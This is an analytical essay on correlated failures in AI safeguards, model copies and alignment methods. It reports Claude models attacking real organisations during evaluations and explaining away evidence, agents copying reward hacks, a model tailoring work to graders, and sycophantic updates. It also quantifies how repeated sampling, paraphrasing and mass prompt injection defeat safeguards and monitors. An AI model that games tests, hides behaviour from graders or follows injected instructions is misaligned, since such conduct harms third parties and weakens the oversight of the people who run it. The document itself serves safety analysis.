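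Voting among AI judges can achieve even less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

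When each safeguard can block a request on its own, adding another never lets more harmful requests through, provided that nobody relaxes the existing ones because of it. It may also block more harmless requests. A vote can do worse than its best member, because two bad judges can overrule a good one. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured combinations of safeguards that can each block on their own, using 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both. Adding the second judge therefore halved the misses, but it would have cut them by about 90% if the two judges' misses had been independent.

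| Combination | One alone | Combined | Combined, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI-written programs, by vote (Ron and colleagues) | 387 failures per million | 131 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Nine AI judges, by vote (Kohli) | 28.2% wrong (best judge) | 28.0% wrong | about 6% wrong |
| Two AI judges, either can block (Yang) | 10.5% missed | 5.2% missed | 1.1% missed |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge, either can block (Yang) | 10.5% missed (judge) | 1.3% missed | 1.4% missed |

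Halving the misses may well justify adding a second judge. But multiplying the miss rates and reporting a residual risk of 1.1% would be a mistake, because the real risk is almost five times as high.

### Which differences help

The last row of the table suggests that combining layers that work in different ways helps. Yang's fixed rules search the text of a proposed action for 174 patterns, without using a language model. They missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than the judge did, but mostly different ones. Only seven dangerous actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few to establish that the two fail independently, and nobody in the experiment was trying to evade them. Pairing AI judges from different companies, by contrast, helped little or not at all.

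A safeguard that works differently from the others still adds little if it rarely catches anything. On a separate set of cases, covering subjects such as cloud services and databases, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut their overall miss rate by about a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed. A developer who tested the rules alone would have seen a clear improvement, even though the whole system was no safer on these cases.

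When every layer is a language model, mixing models seems to help more than changing their instructions. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of three programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain possible if their errors were independent, compared with 27% for groups from a single model. Using different prompts raised that share only from 41% to 44%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors among AI judges, and that its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

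A company's name is a poor guide to how its models fail, so developers need another way to predict which models err differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary writing. They collected up to 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Text with shared patterns compresses better, so poor compression suggests that the models produce text in different ways. To remove the effect of using different characters, they compared each result with the result for the same answers in scrambled order.

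Pairs of models whose text differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and for differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was modest, at −0.22, but the correlation was negative on all ten. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared errors. Shared errors in excess of chance were about half as common in the most different pairs as in the most similar, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou studied only pairs, and have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a larger system more reliable.

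### Alignment methods as layers

The same problem can affect the methods developers use to make a model behave well in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten such methods, each with a 10% chance of failing and each enough on its own to prevent a catastrophe. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

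To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are relatively cheap to use with current models: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By their assessment, all three could fail in the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
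- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Using all three methods may therefore add little protection in these conditions. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations directly. Representation engineering could fail if a model is deceptive, but debate might expose the deception. Unlike debate, representation engineering doesn't depend on a human being able to judge the model's work. Both could still fail if good behaviour does not carry over to new situations, a weakness Dung and Mai attribute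 to six of the seven methods.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning, not by experiment, and call them exploratory. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, or how likely a method is to fail under that condition. Their text and summary table are also inconsistent on whether one method, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and to collusion between AIs. It is uncertain whether debate would work in practice or could fit into the way developers now train their models.

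The arithmetic supports their advice to prioritize methods with different weaknesses, even if these are less reliable on their own. Suppose a developer's existing methods have a 10% chance of all failing together. Adding a method that fails 5% of the time, but only when all the others do, reduces this to 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, reduces it to 3%.

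## Why copies of one model fail together

A popular AI model runs as many thousands of copies at once. The copies all have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. They often share instructions, tools and updates too, so they can fail for the same reason, like safeguards with a common blind spot. But a single copy's failure is enough to do harm, so correlation has a different effect on copies than on safeguards.

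### What correlation changes

Suppose people have a million interactions with a model that fails once in a million. If failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure and only a 0.4% chance of more than four. If all the interactions succeed or fail together, the chance of any failure is one in a million, but when it happens, all million fail. In an intermediate case, 1,000 companies might each write their own instructions for the model, so that one bad set spoils all 1,000 of that company's interactions.

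| How failures occur | Chance of at least one | Average number | Expected harm, if harm grows with the square of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1 | 2 |
| In groups of 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| All together | 0.0001% | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Correlation doesn't change the average of one failure, so if each failure costs $100 regardless of how many others occur, the expected cost is $100 in all three cases. The last column is calculated as if ten simultaneous failures did 100 times as much harm as one. Real harm won't follow this rule exactly, but it can grow faster than the number of failures when the victims need the same help. A pharmacist who receives one wrong prescription from an AI system can phone the doctor, but if every prescription in the city is wrong on the same morning, most pharmacists won't get through.

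Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If every copy of a model reveals the same trade secret, the first leak does nearly all the damage. A mistake that affects a million people in one day will probably be in the news by evening, while a million separate mistakes over a year might never attract attention. In such cases, correlation lowers the expected harm.

Insurers have particular reason to fear simultaneous failures. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies against damage by their AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. Claims average $100 million a year. If they are independent, the total will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer can set its premiums accordingly. If a fault in a shared model causes all the claims, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Even if only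 5% of each company's risk comes from the shared fault, the insurer will face a $10 billion bill about once in 2,000 years.

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this build-up of exposure to a single event. Selling more policies makes independent claims more predictable but increases the loss from a shared event. To limit that loss, an insurer can cap what it will pay for one event, pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, or exclude the event from its policies.

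### The same weights

Identical weights don't by themselves make copies fail at the same time. Two copies can respond differently to the same input, and they usually receive different inputs anyway. Suppose that two copies do answer the same input x, drawn from ordinary use. With p(x) for the elicitation probability and r for the average failure rate, as before, the correlation between their failures is

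Var(p(x)) / (r(1 − r)),

where Var is the variance across inputs. If every input has the same chance of failure, the variance is zero and the copies fail independently. If some inputs always fail and the rest never do, the correlation is 1. For copies that answer unrelated inputs, it is zero in both cases, even though they share every weight.

Shared weights produce a burst of failures only when many copies receive similar inputs at about the same time. Suppose a model always misreads a new tax form. On a normal day, one message in 10,000 concerns the form, but on the day before the filing deadline, one in 100 does. A service with 10 million messages a day will make 1,000 of these mistakes on a normal day and 100,000 on the day before the deadline. A developer who correctly measured the failure rate in a quiet month would have had no warning of this increase.

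Calculator hacking, the fake browser searches described earlier, shows the more gradual pattern. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it analysed, and its rate in GPT-5.1 was higher than that of any other misaligned behaviour in the releases OpenAI compared. Every copy of GPT-5.1 had the habit, but a conversation about poetry would give it no occasion to appear. Failures like these accumulate steadily as suitable requests come in, so anyone who counted them by day could easily have taken them for independent accidents. (OpenAI thinks that replaying old conversations with the new model would have exposed the habit before release.)

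### Ten copies as a panel

Copies that all answer the same question are a different matter. A company might ask ten copies for a forecast and take the average, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. If each copy's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation r, the average of N errors has variance v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The average of M independent errors has variance v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

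M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

This is the formula that Kohli applied to AI judges, with its limit of 1/r for a very large panel.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The measured equivalent stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 for markets of five to 40 copies. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

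Adding randomness to the copies' answers only partly reduces their correlation. When Begin and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, but the ten copies were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent forecasters. At 1.5, they were equivalent to 3.4, but each was right less often. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40.

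Part of the similarity seems to come from preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to give the kind of answer that people or other judges prefer. Begin and colleagues compared open Tulu 3 models before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so few developers would want to skip the stage to preserve diversity.

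The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be on other questions. The figure of 1.4 also applies only to copies answering the same question, so we can't conclude that a million conversations about different subjects contain only 1.4 independent chances of failure.

### Updates

An update can change how every copy behaves on the same day. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days later. According to OpenAI, its usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific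 test for sycophancy and released the update.

The update made failure more likely for all users at once on one large class of inputs, roughly those in which users presented an opinion or a plan. Someone who asked for the boiling point of ethanol probably got the same answer as the day before. Any rate of sycophancy measured in March would have been out of date for every user. A user who opened a new conversation to get a second opinion would also have got it from the same sycophantic model.

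### Shared instructions and surroundings

Most companies that use a model give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that every copy receives before it starts work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that one sentence in an agent's instructions can make cheating much more common. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. When they also mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. A company might add such a sentence to its system prompt, thinking it harmless, and this could raise the rate of cheating across all its agents from 6% to 44%, but only on tasks with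 a faulty test.

A shared environment can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The incidents came from six of 141,006 test runs, all in exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on, and nothing in the instructions limited where the models could look. In four of the six runs, the models attacked the same organisation because the fictional target in their exercise had the same name as a real website.

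Whether to count six runs, three incidents or one misconfiguration depends on the question. The six runs affected three organisations, so a count of victims should be three. If the six runs were independent events, the 95% interval for the number expected in another 141,006 similar runs would be about 2 to 13. If only the three incidents were independent, the interval would be about 0.6 to 9, which is proportionally much wider. Neither interval applies once someone closes the internet connection.

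The six runs used three different models, so identical weights can't be the whole explanation. The environment doesn't fully explain the failures either. In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment that included the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party. That brought the total to seven runs, all in exercises from the same partner. Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July, it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It now thinks the models were biased towards this conclusion, despite considerable evidence against it, and reckless in pursuing their task.

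The revision matters because sealing off the test environment removes only one shared cause. A tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence is part of the model, so every copy will still have it in its next task. In a simulated exercise of the same kind, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. If so, this fault also appears only on similar inputs.

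Copies with the same weights and the same history can still act quite differently by chance. One of the models, an internal research version, stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the run from various points.

### Outside events

An outside event can stop many copies at once even if each would have coped with it alone. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests in a short time that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the street for an answer.

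Suppose that 1,000 self-driving cars each need help once every ten hours, each request takes two minutes, and ten people are on duty to help them. On a normal day, the staff are busy a third of the time. If all the cars ask at once, the last one waits more than three hours. A company could test a single car at a dead traffic light 10,000 times without discovering this problem, because a car tested alone has all ten people available to help it. Any AI service that passes difficult cases to a small human team has the same weakness.

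### Copying between agents

Agents that can see one another's work can also spread failures. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed the tests cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. The cheats they saw were nearly always labelled as rejected, but agents could still learn the method from the record.

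Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This kind of failure takes time to spread, unlike a bad update, so there is a chance to interrupt it. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after a second warning, only two did. The effect also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating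 spreads than of how often it starts.

Evidence from less controlled settings varies widely. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on mathematical conjectures. One found a flaw in the grading, and the trick for exploiting it spread through their shared library in 27 minutes. Only 14% used it, and about a quarter started to audit the others' work, refused to take part or complained. By contrast, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that more than 90% of 533 agents active on a shared message board at OpenAI quickly joined an attack on another company.

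The second figure may overstate how much agents are swayed by example. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who joined in may have been unusually easy to persuade. He also distinguishes spread between agents from spread through something they all read, such as a company's code or a popular website. Stopping agents from talking to one another would prevent only the first kind.

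A monitor can adopt a mistake in much the same way. Anthropic tested a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family.

### Monoculture

The worry that identical systems will fail together is much older than language models. When farmers all plant the same crop, one disease can destroy the whole harvest, and computer security researchers have long made the same point about networks of identical machines. Critics of automated credit scoring have argued that lenders' methods became alike and then failed together when the economy changed. On this view, sharing an algorithm gives everybody better decisions in normal times but a greater risk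 of disaster.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a more accurate algorithm can be a bad trade-off even in normal times. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same list.

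Suppose two firms are each hiring one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. A recruiter ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, and second or last 20% of the time each. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 70% of the time, and second or last 15% each. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate whenever that candidate is in the top two, which is 85% of the time. If each uses its own recruiter, the figure is 88%, because the second recruiter may recognise a good candidate the first one overlooked. But neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, because if its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the good candidate 42.5% of the time with the algorithm and 40.5% with its own recruiter.

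Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but they did not prove that the loss is large. In the example, the loss is three percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the greatest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture in such markets doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The question is still open for other models of monoculture.

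Even if the average loss is small, individuals can suffer badly. If five lenders each wrongly turn down 20% of good applicants, and do so independently, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 3,000. If they all use the same model and it always gives the same answer about an applicant, all five will reject one in five. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, but when they share a model, an applicant rejected by one gains nothing by applying to the others.

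Some AI alignment researchers expect the most advanced AI systems to be very similar, which they call homogeneity. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one. Those that build their own will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers also use their current models to help build the next ones, which may inherit the same faults. If this is right, nearly all the systems in use will be about equally safe or unsafe, depending largely on how safe the first ones are.

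The argument that models fail together is weaker for models that merely have similar designs than for literal copies. Two companies might use the same training method without producing the same hidden flaw, and further training for a particular job can change a model's behaviour. Developers also try to fix one generation's faults in the next.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how society might become unable to recover from what he calls a correlated automation failure as people hand over more work to AI systems. Such a failure could start during a war or a natural disaster, when a few systems misbehave under unfamiliar conditions. Their mistakes make conditions even less familiar for other systems, which then fail too. The systems wouldn't need identical weights, since each failure helps cause the next.

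This scenario is hypothetical, and none of the incidents described here comes close to it. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, could imagine AI systems taking control in some countries while other countries kept control of theirs. Failures would then be highly correlated within a country but much less correlated across the world.

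### One fix for every copy

Identical copies also have a great advantage, which is that one correction repairs them all. A company whose 10,000 employees share a misconception has to retrain each of them, and some will forget. A developer can replace a faulty model everywhere within hours. This is the best reply to the worry about correlation, and it means that the failure rate should be judged together with the time it takes to find and remove a fault. The number of failures before a correction is roughly

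failure rate × interactions per day × days until the correction takes effect.

In a service that handles five billion messages a day, a new fault that affects one in 10,000 causes 1.5 million failures if the fix takes three days and 45 million if it takes 90. Fixing the fault 30 times faster prevents as many failures as making it 30 times rarer. Releasing an update to 1% of users first also helps. The same fault would then cause 5,000 failures on the first day instead of 500,000, which is still enough for someone to notice.

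Developers have generally been faster at stopping faults than at finding them. OpenAI needed about three days to start withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o. Anthropic began its review of hacking tests on July 23, 2026, stopped all such tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. But the earliest dated from April, and the January incident didn't come to light until August. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code, reacted much faster in one incident. It automatically removed a malicious package within about an hour of Mythos 5 uploading it, but 15 systems had already installed it by then.

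A developer can also return to an earlier version of a model during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, a sign that it had learned to tailor its work to its graders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from a version that didn't do this.

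Rolling back to an earlier version works only if that version is sound, so it doesn't help with a fault that all of a developer's models share. Nor can anyone recall open weights that users have already downloaded. Faulty copies can also leave behind records that affect their replacements. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect. Correcting the record was less effective. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. A developer who restores a good model but leaves the bad examples where its agents can read them may soon have the same problem again.

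## How adversarial users change the failure rate

A failure rate averaged over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success. Unlike an ordinary user, who asks a question and takes the answer, an attacker chooses inputs to make the model fail, tries again after a refusal, and keeps whatever works. The attacker may be the user, or an outsider who plants instructions in an email or web page that the user's agent will read.

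*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an early study by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, shows how large the gap can be. The researchers trained a filter to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. On ordinary story openings, the filter cut their rate from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. Someone who read one ordinary continuation a minute would see a failure about once every 23 days. Contractors trying to fool the filter found one in about 20 minutes, or 13 with a software tool.

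The researchers then retrained the filter on the examples that the contractors had found. This roughly doubled the time needed for a successful attack, to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it, but did not change the filter's performance on ordinary stories. Someone who looked only at the failure rate on ordinary stories would have concluded that the retraining had achieved nothing. The team had hoped for a system with no detectable failures and fell well short of that.

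### Asking again

One attacker's repeated attempts add up just as single attempts by many users do. If an input produces the failure once in 1,000 tries and the tries are independent, a single attacker has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. The developer sees a 99.9% refusal rate, but the attacker loses very little with each refusal.

For example, a 500-token answer from a model (a few hundred words) costs two cents at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so ten thousand answers cost $200.

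Being able to keep successful answers matters even more when an attacker needs several of them. Suppose an attacker needs ten harmful answers, and the model gives each one 1% of the time. The chance of getting all ten on the first try is one in 100 billion billion. But an attacker who repeats each request until it succeeds will get all ten in about 1,000 attempts on average.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can recognise a correct answer. Someone who wants a program that breaks into a computer can run each version and see whether it works. A novice who wants to make a dangerous chemical may be unable to tell a correct recipe from a wrong one, and testing every candidate in a laboratory would be slow and risky.

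Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by giving each of their 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times. For comparison, they also took a single answer to each request with the randomness switched off, so that the model always chose the likeliest next word. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
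|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also reversed the ranking of two models. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more requests.

Another model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer to 63% of requests even for a model that never gave one. The judge was probably better than that, because with a false alarm rate above about one in 50,000, it would have flagged more of Olmo-3-7B's requests than it did. It may have made more mistakes with other models' answers. Angell and colleagues tested five small open models, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026,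 and tested them without the extra filters that companies put around their products. The percentages therefore don't apply to those products.

### Choosing the wording

An attacker who repeats the same input has a higher chance of eliciting a failure at least once. An attacker can also search for inputs that are more likely to elicit a failure, and then the highest probability across inputs matters more than the average.

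Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a request. In model A, every wording has a one-in-2,000 chance of producing the failure. In model B, 999 wordings never produce it and one does so half the time. Averaged across the wordings, the failure rate is one in 2,000 for both models. An attacker who works through the list repeatedly needs, on average, 2,000 attempts for a first success with model A and about 1,500 with model B. The second success takes another 2,000 attempts on average with model A, but only two with model B, because the attacker now knows which wording to use. Anyone the attacker tells can also use that wording on every copy of the model.

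Rewording a harmful request can greatly change a real model's chance of answering it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to disguise them. For one request, about spreading hostility to foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective paraphrase. An attacker would need more than 5 million attempts with the original wording for an even chance of success, but would have at least a 28% chance after trying each of the 25 paraphrases once.

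Comparing the original wording with the worst of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but an attacker wants the worst one. The very small probabilities are estimates from importance sampling and could be quite inaccurate. The large ones are easier to check, and direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers in fewer attempts.

A few attackers can also account for most of the failures in a service's traffic. Suppose ordinary interactions fail once in a million, while one interaction in 10,000 is an attack, and 10% of attacks cause a failure. The overall rate is then 11 in a million, and attackers cause 10 of those 11 failures.

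### Why some requests hold out

An attacker who tries each of many harmful requests k times will still get nowhere with some of them. The share of requests that fail on all k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all the requests, where p is a request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Two sets of requests can both succeed 10% of the time on the first attempt, even if every request in one set has a 10% chance and the chances in the other are spread evenly between zero and 20%.

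| Attempts per request | Still refused, if all chances are 10% | Still refused, if chances range from 0 to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.5% |

If every request has the same one-in-ten chance of succeeding on each attempt, each round of attempts removes a tenth of the remaining refusals, so the share of requests still refused falls exponentially. In the mixed set, the easy requests succeed first, leaving the hard ones. Beyond about 100 attempts, ten times as many attempts reduce the refusals only by a factor of ten. The share still refused then follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is 1 in this example.

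The same pattern appears in real data, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed for attacks on 159 harmful prompts and for attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each prompt or problem, the remaining chance of failure fell exponentially as attempts increased. For most of the models, the average over the whole set followed a power law. (Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the share still refused once that share is small.)

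They proved that the exponent b depends on the requests least likely to succeed. Refusals decline as a power law if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests with a single-attempt success probability of p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. When b is smaller, more requests have a success probability near zero, and refusals decline more slowly over repeated attempts. Llama 3 8B, the only attacked model that did not follow a power law, fits this explanation. The attack eventually succeeded on every prompt, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the decline, and refusals fell faster than any power law.

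A developer who sees an attack succeed on half of the requests within ten attempts can't assume that it will succeed on nearly all of the rest within 100. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest first estimating the spread of single-attempt success probabilities, then calculating the power law from that. On artificial data where the true exponent was known, this reduced the relative error in the exponent by a factor of about ten compared with fitting a line directly to the success rates.

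Variation between inputs can help or hinder an attacker, depending on what they need. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request and cannot reword it may find that the model strongly resists that request. In the table, the model withstands 100 attempts on 5% of requests when the chances vary, and on almost none when they are equal. But an attacker who can reword the request, or who would be satisfied with any of several harmful answers, can look for the version the model is least likely to resist, and greater variation makes that version more likely to succeed.

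### Success rates by number of attempts

Some system cards now report how attack success grows with the number of attempts. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results for a benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections, which Gray Swan selected from attacks that people submitted to public competitions:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
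| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks on most of the other companies' models in the comparison had success rates between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. If each attempt against Fable 5 had an independent 0.6% chance of success, the rate at 15 attempts would be about 8.6%. The actual rate is lower, which is expected if some attacks or scenarios are much more likely to succeed than others.

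In a test reported in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, an automated attacker targeted the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time. When the attacker made 200 attempts at each goal, at least one attempt succeeded for 21% of the goals. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that figure would have been 58%.

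Adding safeguards reduced the single-attempt rate by a quarter, to 0.32%, but the 200-attempt rate stayed at 21%. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, safeguards cut the single-attempt rate from 12% to 8%, while the 200-attempt rate rose from 43% to 50%. The tests covered few scenarios (21% is three out of 14), so the increase could easily be chance. But the results show that a safeguard can lower the average without stopping a persistent attacker.

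The rate also depends on how skilled the attacker is. Gray Swan repeated its test in 40 coding scenarios with a stronger automated attacker, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks. With the dedicated defences off, the share of successful attempts rose from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5. A customer who chose Opus 5 for its lower rate in the first test would have picked the model that did worse in the second. The ranking also reversed with the defences on.

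Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios Gray Swan used to test it. All successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test came through the older model that answers some of its requests. The percentages from this test are therefore not forecasts of what real attackers will achieve, and neither are those from the weaker attacker.

Reusing old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. Professional testers developed attacks against a web-browsing agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and these succeeded at least once in 80% of the test environments. When Anthropic tried the same attacks on Mythos Preview, they worked in only one of 148 environments. Mythos Preview may well be much more robust, but Anthropic acknowledges that the testers had not yet looked for its particular weaknesses.

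### Measuring effort instead

Real attackers can't always make 200 attempts, let alone 10,000. Each attempt takes time, and a company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests and close the accounts that send them. Anthropic says of its tests that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

A small calculation shows how much blocking can help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the account closed with probability d. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

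p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is one in 1,000 and d is 1%, the attacker has a 9% chance of success per account. If d is 10%, the chance is 1%. An attacker who can open new accounts will still succeed after about 1,000 attempts on average, but will need about 11 accounts in the first case and about 100 in the second. Blocking therefore works best when new accounts are expensive or hard to get. It doesn't work against someone who runs an open model privately.

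Prompt injection is harder to limit in this way, because an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, so that each user's agent sees only one attempt. If each agent independently had a 0.07% chance of obeying the email's instructions, the attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success.

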